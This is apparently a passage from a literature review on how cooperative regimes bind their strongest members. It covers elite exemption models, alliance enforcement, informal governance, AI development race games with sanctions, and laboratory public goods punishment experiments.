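Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that a larger elite prefers more equality if both groups' efforts are equally productive, because each elite member benefits more from the efforts of other elite members and has fewer ordinary members to rely on. In the example, an elite that makes up less than a third of the population chooses exemption however mild the penalty is. This suggests that a single dominant member would also choose exemption, but the result depends on how much the leader's effort contributes. If one company ran most of the dangerous systems in an industry, its care would do much more for everyone than its share of the membership implies, and it could gain from being bound.

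Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that the elite accepts more equality when an extra unit of effort becomes more valuable, provided cooperation does not become more rewarding overall. If everyone just becomes more prosperous, the elite benefits without changing its conduct. They use this to explain Japan's reforms after 1868, when leaders who feared foreign navies abolished the samurai's legal privileges although commoners had made few demands for equality. A leader should likewise accept more equality when facing a danger that each actor's care could substantially reduce.

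Acemoglu and Wolitzky's main example of the effect of weaker penalties is British labour law. According to them, an 1867 act ended whipping and imprisonment for workers who broke their contracts, and Parliament repealed the unequal law in 1875. This order of events fits the theory, but trade unions were also growing and more men had gained the vote, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the causes of the repeal complex. They chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

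### Where the model stops short

Everyone in the game observes everyone else's effort perfectly, so no elite member is ever wrongly sanctioned. In practice, false sanctions could easily outweigh the leader's gain from being bound. At the elite's optimum in the example, an elite member would lose about 0.068 from a penalty. If inspectors wrongly penalised elite members in one round out of ten, the expected loss would be about 0.007, which is the entire gain. A leader that resists inspection may therefore be sincerely worried about accuracy, and improving the regime's evidence removes one of the leader's reasons to stay out.

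Penalties in the model also fall only on people who shirk. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare legal equality with exemption for the elite, and neither arrangement includes attacks on rivals who comply. Adding such attacks is simple. If an ordinary member who complies still has a probability e of being penalised each round, the constraint becomes

x ≤ δB + (1 − e)g

which is the deterrence margin again, with the loss of future cooperation added. Suppose that the penalty is 0.1, the elite is exempt and half of compliant members are penalised anyway. The others' payoff falls from 0.774 to 0.717 and the elite's falls from 0.874 to 0.817. If every compliant member were penalised, effort would drop to 0.25, as if the state had no penalties, and the elite would get 0.75.

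An elite in this game would therefore never want to punish members who comply, because it benefits from their effort and gains nothing from their losses. A company that takes a rival's customers, or a state that fears a rival's army, has a motive to punish even a compliant rival, and the model leaves that motive out. The result supports impersonal enforcement where members mainly need one another's cooperation, but it applies much less to regimes whose members compete.

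The model's largest gap concerns the enforcer. The state has no preferences and carries out whatever penalties the equilibrium requires, including those against the elite. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that in practice somebody has to take the means of coercion out of the elite's hands, as Japan's new government did when it disarmed the samurai and set up a professional police force. They leave to future work the question of how to keep such enforcers independent. In many regimes, nobody has the power to bind the leader, even under the conditions where the model shows that the leader would want to be bound.

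### Who punishes the strongest member

Punishing a violator burdens the punisher, so each member of a group would rather leave it to another. This is the second-order enforcement problem, and it is worst when the violator is powerful. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) analyse it through the United States' pressure on Denmark over Greenland, an autonomous Danish territory. In their simplest game, the United States does better by applying pressure whatever Denmark does, and Denmark does better by giving in than by resisting alone. Only Denmark's other NATO allies can change that outcome.

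Each ally decides whether to help enforce the alliance's norm against coercing a member. If n others enforce, an ally that joins them gets

V + R − K/(n + 1)

where V is the value it places on preserving the norm, R is the satisfaction of helping a wronged partner, and K is the cost of the confrontation, which the enforcers split. An ally that stays out gets

W − S × n/N

where W is the benefit of avoiding a quarrel and S is the shame of standing aside, which grows with the share of the N allies that enforce. (Adl and Williams use more symbols, since they separate each amount from the weight an ally gives it.)

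This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to act only if enough others will. Suppose there are ten allies besides the violator, with V = 2, R = 1, K = 10, W = 2 and S = 2. An ally that expects four others to enforce gets 1 from joining and 1.2 from staying out, so it stays out. If it expects five others, which is the tipping number, it gets 1.33 from joining and 1 from staying out, so it joins. All ten enforcing is an equilibrium, and so is nobody enforcing, even though the allies have the same values in both.

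Adl and Williams point out that within NATO the most likely violator of this norm is also the ally on which the others most depend for enforcement. In the example, a violator that can hit back harder might double the cost K to 20, which would raise the tipping number from five to eight. If the allies also feared losing its military protection, and the benefit of keeping quiet therefore rose from 2 to 3, no ally would enforce even if the other nine did. The norm's text and the allies' belief in it would not have changed, but the norm would no longer effectively bind the strongest member.

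The theory suggests some remedies. When an ally commits publicly and early, fewer others have to be persuaded. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's 2025 decision to spend 42 billion kroner on Arctic and North Atlantic defence in this way. Anything that lets enforcers share costs, such as compensation for those whose trade suffers, has a similar effect.

The payoffs may nevertheless make enforcement look too easy, because only allies that enforce receive V. A norm that protects one small country also protects the others, even those that don't enforce it. If allies that stay out also received V once the norm was safe, even with the original cost of 10 an ally would get 2.2 from staying out and 2 from joining nine others, so the equilibrium in which everyone enforces would disappear. Restoring it would require much stronger shame or reciprocity, or some way to exclude free-riders from the group's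 protection.

Adl and Williams tried to test the theory by having eight AI language models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games of five rounds each. They expected more escalation when Russia acted as a spoiler, since an uncooperative player should make the others doubt that enforcement would succeed. In the English-language games, however, players escalated less often with the spoiler (16.1 per cent of rounds) than without it (22.2 per cent). Adl and Williams suggest that an openly disruptive player may have encouraged the others to show restraint.

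The simulation is weak evidence about tipping numbers in either direction. NATO was a single player, so the games had no coalition of allies to tip. The measure of escalation also included economic sanctions, which an ally might use either to coerce a neighbour or to enforce the norm against coercion. Adl and Williams classify 1,160 of their 3,615 game files as output from a mock program instead of real AI models. They restrict their main tests to English games partly for this reason, but 317 of those games carry the same label, and the reported sample size matches the full set of English games, including these 317.

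### Rules with an escape for the strongest

Members that cannot force the strongest state to obey may still prefer to keep it in the regime. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), argues that international organisations keep such a state by combining formal rules with informal ways around them. A state with a good alternative to membership cannot credibly promise to follow a rule when its vital interests are at stake, because everyone knows it could leave, whereas a weak state can make that promise because it lacks a better alternative.

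*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) later summarised the theory and described the resulting bargain. The leading state gets temporary control when it cares intensely about an issue. In exchange, weaker states get more votes and other formal rights than their power would justify, and these determine what the organisation does in ordinary times.

Overriding the rules must harm the leading state, usually through bad publicity, and the harm has to fall within a certain range. Suppose staying in a regime is worth 20 to the state, and it loses 1 by obeying an unfavourable ruling in an ordinary dispute and 30 by obeying one in a rare crisis. If it loses 8 by overriding a ruling, it will obey in ordinary disputes, override the rules in a crisis, and remain a member. If it loses only 0.5, it will override every ruling against it. If it loses 25, it will leave when a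 crisis comes, because losing 20 is better than losing 25 or 30.

The weaker members will leave if they lose more from the leader's overrides than they gain from its cooperation the rest of the time. According to Stone, this limits how opportunistic the leader can be. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) reach a related conclusion in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, which models project finance. In their model, a successful organisation has to restrain its strongest member's influence to keep the others participating, but its officials still bias their recommendations towards that member.

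Unlike the elite in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, Stone's leader can leave. This weakens both threats in that model, since a state with other options loses less when cooperation ends, and the group may be unable to penalize it. A leader's exemption may therefore come more from its alternatives than from its ability to punish others. Members who want to bind it could try to make those alternatives less attractive, for example by refusing to trade in the regulated technology with anyone outside the regime.

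The design of an organisation affects how easily a leader can override it. Stone argues that courts offer the most protection, because judges must justify their decisions by legal reasoning and everyone regards pressure on them as improper, and that executives with wide discretion and closed meetings offer the least. He expects informal control to be most common where power is very unequal and the leader's interests are volatile, and formal rules to matter more as power spreads. Verdier, in *The dilemma of informal governance*, objects that this account does not explain informal arrangements among countries of comparable power. This limits the theory's scope, but it still best fits a regime with one clear leader.

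Stone's bargain is much more worrying for safety than for trade or lending, because it binds the leader in ordinary disputes but releases it when the stakes are highest. If a government overrides a lending rule once in ten years, the others can absorb the loss. A leading developer of a dangerous technology may care most about the rules just when it is about to take its greatest risk. A single override could then cause the disaster the regime was meant to prevent, even if compliance had been excellent until then.

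### Restraint by a leader that expects to decline

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, gives leaders another reason to accept limits. He studied the settlements that followed major wars, when a victorious state suddenly has far more power than its neighbours. It can dominate them, abandon them, or build institutions that restrain its own power as well as theirs. Weaker states fear the first two options. If the leader reassures them by restraining itself, which Ikenberry calls "strategic restraint", they may commit themselves to an order that serves its interests long after its advantage has shrunk.

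He compares such orders to constitutions, which reduce what a party gains by winning any one election. Losers can accept defeat because it is limited and temporary. In a safety regime, a company that falls behind might accept the rules more readily if the current leader could not use them to shut it out permanently.

Ikenberry expects a leader with a larger advantage to be better able to build institutions, because it can more easily give up immediate gains and weaker states are more eager for protection. Acemoglu and Wolitzky predict that a leader that can impose harsher penalties will bind itself less. They differ partly because Acemoglu and Wolitzky's elite keeps its position permanently, while Ikenberry's victor has suddenly gained power and wants to use it to secure future benefits before it fades.

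In the earlier figures, an exempt elite gets 1.45 a round under the harsh penalty and the others get 0.32, while everyone would get 1 if all made the efficient effort. A leader that accepted equality would give up 0.45 in each round it was ahead. But if a rival overtook it, it would get 0.68 more in each round under equality than under an exempt rival. The leader should therefore accept equality if it expects to be behind for more than about 40 per cent of the future, after allowing for how much less it values later rounds.

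A leader would have much less reason to accept binding rules if it expected only to lose some power without being overtaken, or if it expected to gain a permanent lead by winning a race. The calculation also assumes that the next leader would honour the arrangement, so the institution's durability matters at least as much as its fairness. Ikenberry thinks institutions hold better among democracies. But he notes that even in his main example, the order the United States built after 1945, the leader tried to bind other states while keeping itself as free as possible.

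### Why weak actors need general rules

A leader may regret its restraint once circumstances change, and the weaker members then need to hold it to the rules. Gowder argues in *The logic of commitment* that they can do this reliably only if the law serves the interests of everyone whose help they need. People have little reason to defend a law that ignores their interests. They also need to believe that others will defend it, and a law that visibly takes everyone's interests into account gives them grounds for that belief.

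Suppose the largest of eleven shipping lines seizes a small competitor's cargo. If the harbour's rules protect every line from seizure unless it has broken a published norm, the other nine can see that their own protection is threatened too. If the rules protect only certain named lines, those left off the list lose nothing by keeping quiet and may pick up the victim's customers. Sanctions on named rivals isolate their target in the same way, because the rest of the group can tell themselves that they are not rivals and will not be next.

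The leader can also divide its opponents with favours. In the alliance example, when the cost of confrontation was 20, an ally would join only if at least eight of the other nine did. A violator could then prevent enforcement by buying off two allies. Each private exemption can serve as a bribe, so a norm against exemptions protects the coalition as well as equal treatment.

Even members with a common interest may disagree about whether the leader has broken a rule, and each may hesitate to act because it cannot tell what the others think. Gowder argues that a constitutional court can solve this problem without any force of its own. When the court announces that officials have broken the law, each citizen learns that the others have heard the same thing and may be ready to act. In principle, a newspaper editor whom everybody trusted could make the announcement instead. In a safety regime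 with no authority above its leader, an inspectorate that published its findings about all members could serve the same purpose, provided the members were willing to act on them.

This argument requires the law to be general only among those whose power the coalition needs. In ancient Athens, Gowder notes, poor male citizens had the same legal rights as rich ones because the city depended on them to restrain the powerful. Women, slaves and resident foreigners lacked those rights because they had no such leverage. A safety regime among a few capable states or companies could likewise restrain how its leader treats the other members but leave everyone else unprotected.

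The balance of power can also change after the members have agreed on the rules. Gowder imagines a kingdom in which the nobles control the army and so can make the monarch obey the law. The monarch then builds a central army, and the nobles can no longer resist alone. They may win over the merchants by extending the law's protection to them, which would make the law more general. But general rules only help people use the power they already have, so if the nobles and merchants together are still too weak, the monarch can ignore the law.

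## Technology race models in which a sanction slows a competitor

Unlike a fine, a suspended licence or a lost research partner slows a developer's work directly. In a race, that delay helps the developer's competitors, so a competitor that enforces a safety rule this way may benefit from the penalties it imposes. Several models of technology races show how this affects safety.

### The race game

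*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to be first with a powerful AI system, though the model fits other technologies with a large prize for the winner. Two developers each choose SAFE or UNSAFE work in every round. With the main parameter values, safe work costs 1 and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The developers share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete 100 steps wins 10,000. If they tie, they split the prize. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything, and the risk rises with the share of rounds in which it worked unsafely.

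The table shows what a developer earns per round on average, depending on the risk of disaster for a winner that always works unsafely.

| Developer's work and its rival's | Risk 20% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Both unsafe | 62 | 31 | 8 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 122 | 61 | 15 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 20 per cent, developers do best if both work unsafely. At 60 per cent, they would prefer that both worked safely, but each earns more by working unsafely whatever the other does. At 90 per cent, a developer whose rival works safely does best by working safely too.

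Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, to see which conduct spreads. Unsafe work takes over when the risk is below about 78 per cent, but it is better for the developers as a group only when the risk is below about 33 per cent. They call the range between those figures the dilemma zone, and it is the only range in which regulation helps.

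Two familiar remedies fail when the finish is close. In the first, a developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, but a rival that gains half a step in the first round stays ahead to the end. In the second, a regulator takes away a violator's income for any round in which it detects unsafe work. This penalty is too small to deter, because the income is only 2.4 a round, while the prize is worth 150 a round to an unsafe developer that wins. Detection deters much better when the finish is a million steps away, because the income then matters more than the prize.

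### Sanctions that cut speed

In a later paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a way for safe developers to slow unsafe ones. A punisher always works safely. If its rival worked unsafely in the previous round, the punisher reduces the rival's speed and loses some of its own. In practice, a punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to share knowledge.

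Suppose the sanction cuts the rival's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. The unsafe rival slows from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins the race. By the model's formulas, the punisher earns roughly 70 a round, compared with 51 against a rival that works safely, so it is better off if its rival breaks the rule. The second-order enforcement problem does not arise here because punishing benefits the punisher.

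Punishers can take over even where the sanction leaves developers worse off, because they beat any unsafe developer they meet. This happens at a disaster risk of 20 per cent, where developers earn 62 each if all work unsafely and 51 if all work safely. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation because they measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs. If a disaster also hurt bystanders, unsafe work would be worth allowing in fewer cases.

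The sanction can also work when it slows the punisher as much as the target. If each loses 0.75 in speed, the unsafe developer still wins but needs about 132 rounds instead of 67, so it earns about half as much per round. Punishers then prevail over unsafe developers at risks above 67 per cent instead of 78 per cent. If each loses 1.5, neither can finish, and punishers prevail throughout the dilemma zone. In ordinary cooperation games, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher.

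However, punishers do not dominate permanently. Once nobody works unsafely, safe developers who never punish do just as well as punishers and can replace them. Unsafe developers can then return, and the cycle starts again.

Han and colleagues also tried rewards, in which a developer slows itself down to speed up a safe rival. Rewards don't cause over-regulation, but they improve safety only if the rival gains more speed than the giver loses. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

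In their model, only safe developers impose sanctions, and only on unsafe ones. They note that a developer might also slow a competitor for "nefarious" reasons, for example with a cyberattack. The example extends to this case. If a developer used the same sanction on a safe rival, the rival would stop, and the developer would again earn roughly 70 a round instead of 51. The rival would lose 1 a round if it kept paying for safety, but if it worked unsafely it could still move at half speed and earn about 1.7 a round. It would lose the race in either case, so it would not face the disaster. If developers impose the sanction regardless of conduct, it therefore encourages the unsafe work that it deters when imposed only on unsafe developers.

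### Punishing only broken promises

A regulator often doesn't know whether a technology is risky enough for sanctions to help. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues propose letting developers choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Before a race, each of two developers can promise to work safely, and the promise binds only if both make it. A developer that breaks a binding promise loses speed. One that refuses to promise can work unsafely without penalty.

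Developers in this version follow one of five strategies:

- promise, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks its own
- promise and keep the promise, but never punish
- promise and then cheat
- refuse to promise and work unsafely
- refuse to promise but work safely anyway

Developers of the first two types work unsafely if their rival refuses to promise.

When the risk is low, developers that refuse to promise and work unsafely dominate, so the over-regulation disappears. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that keep their promises and punish dominate. At higher risks, most developers work safely without promising.

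The earlier table helps to explain why refusing to commit stops being the better choice as the risk rises. Refusers face no formal punishment, but they lose the benefit of their rivals' restraint, because promise-keepers work unsafely against them. At a risk of 60 per cent, an unsafe refuser earns 31 against a promise-keeper, while two promise-keepers earn 51 each, less any cost of making the commitment. At 20 per cent, the refuser earns 62, which is more than two promise-keepers each earn. Nobody has to measure the risk for this to work, provided the developers' own earnings reflect it.

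Developers who promise to work safely and then break that promise are harder to eliminate. Some persist if punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows them. Han and colleagues therefore stress that members need an effective way to punish broken promises, such as damaging a cheat's public reputation.

Sanctions from an outside institution, which slowed cheats at no cost to the racers, gave similar results. When the institution instead penalised all unsafe work, whether or not anyone had promised to work safely, it over-regulated in the low-risk zone just as competitors did. A neutral enforcer therefore does not solve that problem, and the racers still have a stake in each penalty. If the institution cuts a cheat's speed by 1, the honest partner wins the whole prize and earns about 100 a round instead of 51. That partner would have a strong motive to make false accusations, but the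 model leaves this out because the institution always knows who cheated.

The commitment system treats everyone who joins alike, but a leading developer can refuse to join. In the model, all developers start level, so each has much to lose if its rival stops being careful. A developer with a long lead might win even against an unsafe rival, and would then lose little by refusing. Its refusal would also release the rival from its promise, so both would work unsafely.

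### How people behave in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short version of the race for money. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Players competed in pairs as rival companies, with the same step sizes and round payoffs as in the model. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

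Players chose unsafe work 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at maximum risks of both 60 and 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two players who always worked unsafely could expect about 27 points each, compared with 59 if both always worked safely.

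The setback resembles a penalty that becomes more likely with each violation, so the result suggests that raising the expected penalty may not be enough to deter unsafe work. But players who expected to lose the race had no reason to fear the setback, no matter how likely it was.

The opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of unsafe work. In a level race, a player who had just worked safely had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe work if the opponent had just worked unsafely. This finding and the results on race position come from exploratory analysis.

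The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players worked safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe work by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han excluded players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, players further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to work unsafely again. When the analysis does not separate these cases, it shows no tendency for players who were behind to take more risks.

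The rules of the game could also explain some of the effect. A player with little hope of winning could work unsafely to get a higher payoff each round at almost no risk, whereas a real developer in last place might still cause an accident.

### How language models behave in the race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player race on seven language models, with the same payoffs, prize and risk levels. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for humans.

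Individual people differed widely at every risk level, whereas each model tended to stick to a narrow range of behaviour. Two Gemini models worked unsafely in every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. Claude Opus 5 almost always worked unsafely at low risk and almost never did at high risk, while GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe work stayed between 12 and 15 per cent at all three levels. A threatened penalty might therefore completely change one model's behaviour and have no effect on another's.

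Race position had no consistent effect on how often the models worked unsafely. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano worked unsafely 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last. When the prompt gave it a risk-seeking persona, it did so 63 per cent of the time when leading or tied and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because players that often work unsafely tend to end up in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano, without a persona, worked unsafely about 85 per cent of the time in any position.

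The models may not have understood the race well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this understanding in detail on a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of questions that required it to update the state of the race after a move.

### What happens when a sanction pushes a rival back

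Neither experiment tested sanctions, so any conclusion about enforcement is an inference. If actors that fall behind take more risks, a sanction that pushes a rival back could increase unsafe conduct. If a player has an even chance of working unsafely after both sides have worked safely, putting that player two steps further behind would raise the chance to about 64 per cent, based on the human estimates. The opponent might then work unsafely too.

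The same estimates suggest that sanctions are dangerous mainly when the rival has complied. Players who had just worked unsafely did not become more reckless when they were further behind, so sanctions based on conduct might not backfire in this way. But the evidence is thin, and players in the experiment fell behind through their own and their opponents' choices. People might react quite differently to a competitor that deliberately slowed them.

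*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one equilibrium, the follower always develops at full speed, while the leader may hold back until the follower catches up. After that, both can keep pace with safety research. Pushing the follower back would not make it develop faster, and its technology adds no danger until it reaches the frontier.

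The leader's behaviour could still become more dangerous. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of top speed. Getting ahead of safety research brings disaster at a rate of 0.75, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If the two firms are level, each gets a payoff of 0.40 if both hold back and 0.36 if both race. Each is willing to hold back because it knows that if it started racing, the other would too.

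If a sanction permanently freezes one firm's technology, the other gets 0.50 from keeping pace with safety research and 0.57 from racing, so it races. Fudenberg and Koh do not model sanctions, but their equations imply that a leader can lose its reason for restraint when its rival can no longer respond.

An enforcer could threaten to confiscate the prize instead of slowing a developer, which would leave everyone's position in the race unchanged. In the race game, if the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, confiscating all the winnings of 45 per cent of unsafe winners would raise their total chance of losing everything to 78 per cent. That is just enough for safe work to prevail in the model, although people in the experiment did not respond to a similar increase in risk. The threat would apply equally to leaders and laggards. But the enforcer would have to take the prize from a developer that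 had just won the race and might by then be more powerful than any enforcer.

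## Laboratory experiments with people: who gets punished and who is exempt

The players in the race experiments could not punish each other. Economists have mostly studied punishment with the public goods game, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a project that benefits all of them. In a common version, four people each receive 20 tokens, which are worth money, and decide at the same time how many to contribute. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every member, including those who contributed nothing.

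Each token contributed to the project therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to its contributor. Each player ends the round with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three end with 24 each and the free rider with 44. Contributing nothing instead of everything earns a player 12 more tokens whatever the others do, much as a careless laundry owner saves money whatever the neighbours do.

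Experimenters then add a second stage, called peer punishment, in which players see what everyone contributed and may pay to reduce one another's earnings. Suppose a deduction point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. If each of the three contributors assigns the free rider 2 points, each punisher gives up 2 tokens and the free rider loses 18. The free rider ends with 26 tokens, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. But if full contributors could also expect to lose 9 tokens to punishment, the free rider would lose only 9 more than they did. That is less than the 12 tokens gained by not contributing, so free riding would again be more profitable.

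### How peers choose whom to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four throughout. Others joined a new, randomly drawn group every round, so they had almost no chance of benefiting later from punishing someone. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by a tenth, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

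The students' average contributions rose from 7.5 tokens without punishment to 17.0 with it in the fixed groups, and from 3.7 to 11.5 in the reshuffled groups. In the last round, 82.5 per cent of people in fixed groups contributed everything when punishment was possible, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing when it was not. If the players had cared only about money, none would have punished others or feared punishment.

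Punishment depended heavily on conduct. In the fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and lost about two-thirds of their earnings. People who contributed more than the average received far fewer points. Nobody had announced a standard, but the fixed groups developed their own, usually full contribution. The reshuffled groups never developed one, and even in their last round with punishment, the most common contribution was 15 tokens, chosen by only 14 per cent of players. A published norm might have helped these groups most, because their members had no shared history from which to infer one.

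The design also prevented players from pursuing a rival. Fehr and Gächter kept everyone anonymous and shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so a player could not tell who had contributed what in earlier rounds. Punishment was impersonal partly because players could respond only to the contributions in the current round.

Even when anonymous, people sometimes punish others who contributed as much as they did or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) called this antisocial punishment in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. They ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, using fixed groups, ten rounds of each version and the 3-to-1 deduction points described above. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in five of the cities.

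| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. The cities differed little in how harshly people punished free riders but greatly in antisocial punishment, and in some of them people punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed (rank correlation −0.90).

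Free riders in those cities also responded less to punishment, perhaps because antisocial punishment reduced how much punishment they could avoid by contributing more. Herrmann and colleagues mention this possibility, but add that people in some cities may have felt less ashamed of a low contribution. Their data cannot separate the two explanations.

Png treats false sanctions and missed violations as equally damaging, but false sanctions may be worse. Herrmann and colleagues compared groups within the same city and found that contributions were 1.3 tokens lower for each extra point of antisocial punishment, but only 0.5 tokens higher for each extra point of punishment against free riders. The comparison probably understates the benefit of punishing free riders, because groups with many free riders have both more people to punish and lower contributions.

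Revenge was one likely motive, since people who had just been punished tended to punish high contributors more in the next round. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the natural people to suspect. Another possible motive, closer to rivalry, is wanting to finish ahead of the others. A deduction point takes 3 tokens from the target and only 1 from the punisher, so a player can gain on anyone by punishing them, including a high contributor.

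Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best when it supplements good courts and police. The study compared only 16 groups of students, so the pattern could have other causes. In a commentary on the study, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* noted that China has little antisocial punishment and little democracy.

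### Revenge, mistakes and short games

Anonymity protects punishers from retaliation in these experiments. When the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let players strike back at whoever had punished them, they avenged about a quarter of all punishments, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 115*. They often avenged even fair and proportionate punishments, and cooperation fell. A company or state usually knows who sanctioned it, so the standard game understates the second-order enforcement problem.

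Players in the standard game also see contributions perfectly. *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012) reviews an experiment by Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni in which players received only a noisy signal of what others had contributed. Adding punishment to that game lowered both contributions and earnings. Safety inspectors also work with imperfect evidence, so this result may be a better guide to a young regime than experiments in which punishment succeeded under perfect observation. An enforcer with better evidence than ordinary members would have an advantage that most of these experiments leave out.

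Short games have the opposite bias and make peer punishment look more wasteful than it would be in a lasting group. Several studies, including those in the 16 cities, found that groups earned less with punishment than without it once the experimenters subtracted its costs. Most of those games lasted about ten rounds. When Gächter, Renner and Sefton kept groups together for 50 rounds, punishment raised earnings. Players do much of their punishing early, while they are establishing a standard, and a longer game gives them more time to benefit from the cooperation that follows.

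The low stakes are harder to allow for. Fehr and Gächter's participants earned about $34 for two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. Nobody could go bankrupt or lose a war, and a participant could satisfy a sense of justice for a few dollars. Each missing token also did the same small amount of harm, whereas one careless laundry in a district of wooden buildings could start a fire that destroyed many of them. Laboratory averages of 17 or 18 tokens out of 20 are therefore less reassuring for a safety regime than for a group sharing the cost of a well.

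### Rules about who may punish whom

In *Legitimate punishment, feedback, and the enforcement of cooperation*, Faillo, Grieco and Zarri (2013) tested a form of peer punishment in which players may punish only those who contributed less than they did. This rule makes antisocial punishment impossible, and a group's highest contributors cannot be punished at all. It also prevents hypocrisy, since free riders cannot punish anyone. However, if all four members of a group contribute nothing, nobody can be punished.

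In the experiment, 168 students at the University of Trento played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. A third could punish freely. Another third had to follow the rule and saw everyone's contributions. The rest also had to follow the rule, but saw only the group's average and the contributions of members who had contributed less than they did.

When people could punish freely, they aimed 19.5 per cent of their punishment points at someone who had contributed more than they had. More than half of those points went to people who had also contributed more than the group's average. With the rule and full information, contributions and earnings were both significantly higher, although players assigned about as many points as under free punishment. The gain came from how people reacted to punishment. Low contributors gave more after being punished under the rule but not under free punishment, where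 punished high contributors gave less.

When players could not see how much the higher contributors had given, the rule did not help, and contributions were about the same as under free punishment. A punished player knew that somebody had contributed more, but not how much more, and so could not tell how much to give to avoid punishment next time. Faillo and colleagues changed only the information between the two restricted versions, so this is good evidence for publishing the norm as well as restricting who can punish.

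Groups often choose such restrictions themselves. Faillo and colleagues describe an experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman in which players voted on whom the group could punish. Most groups eventually banned punishing people who contributed more than average, and this raised contributions and earnings. When Noussair and Tan repeated the experiment with players whose contributions differed in value to the group, voting did not lead groups to the most efficient rule. Members of a safety regime often differ in this way, since the same precaution matters far more at the largest developer than at the smallest.

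Casari and Luini tested another restriction, which left everyone eligible but allowed a punishment only if at least two members asked for it. Andreoni and Gee report that this produced a net gain over time. The rule prevents a player with a grudge or a desire to compete from punishing someone alone, but two rivals of the same target could still punish them together.

### Handing punishment to a central enforcer

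Andreoni and Gee removed the punishers' discretion. Each of four players had 5 tokens. A token earned $3 for a player who kept it, or $2 for every member if it went into the group project. A computer then penalised only the lowest contributor. The penalty was the amount by which that player had out-earned the second-lowest contributor, plus $3.

Suppose the contributions are 5, 5, 4 and 2. Before any penalty, the lowest contributor is $6 ahead of the second lowest, so the penalty is $9 and the lowest contributor ends up $3 behind. That player would have earned more by contributing a little more. The same then applies to whoever is lowest, so in theory everyone ends up contributing 5. Lemos and Stein expect a similar process when enforcers target the worst offenders. Players could not avoid the penalty by agreeing on a low contribution, because each paid $3 if they all tied below 5. All of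 them knew the rule before they chose.

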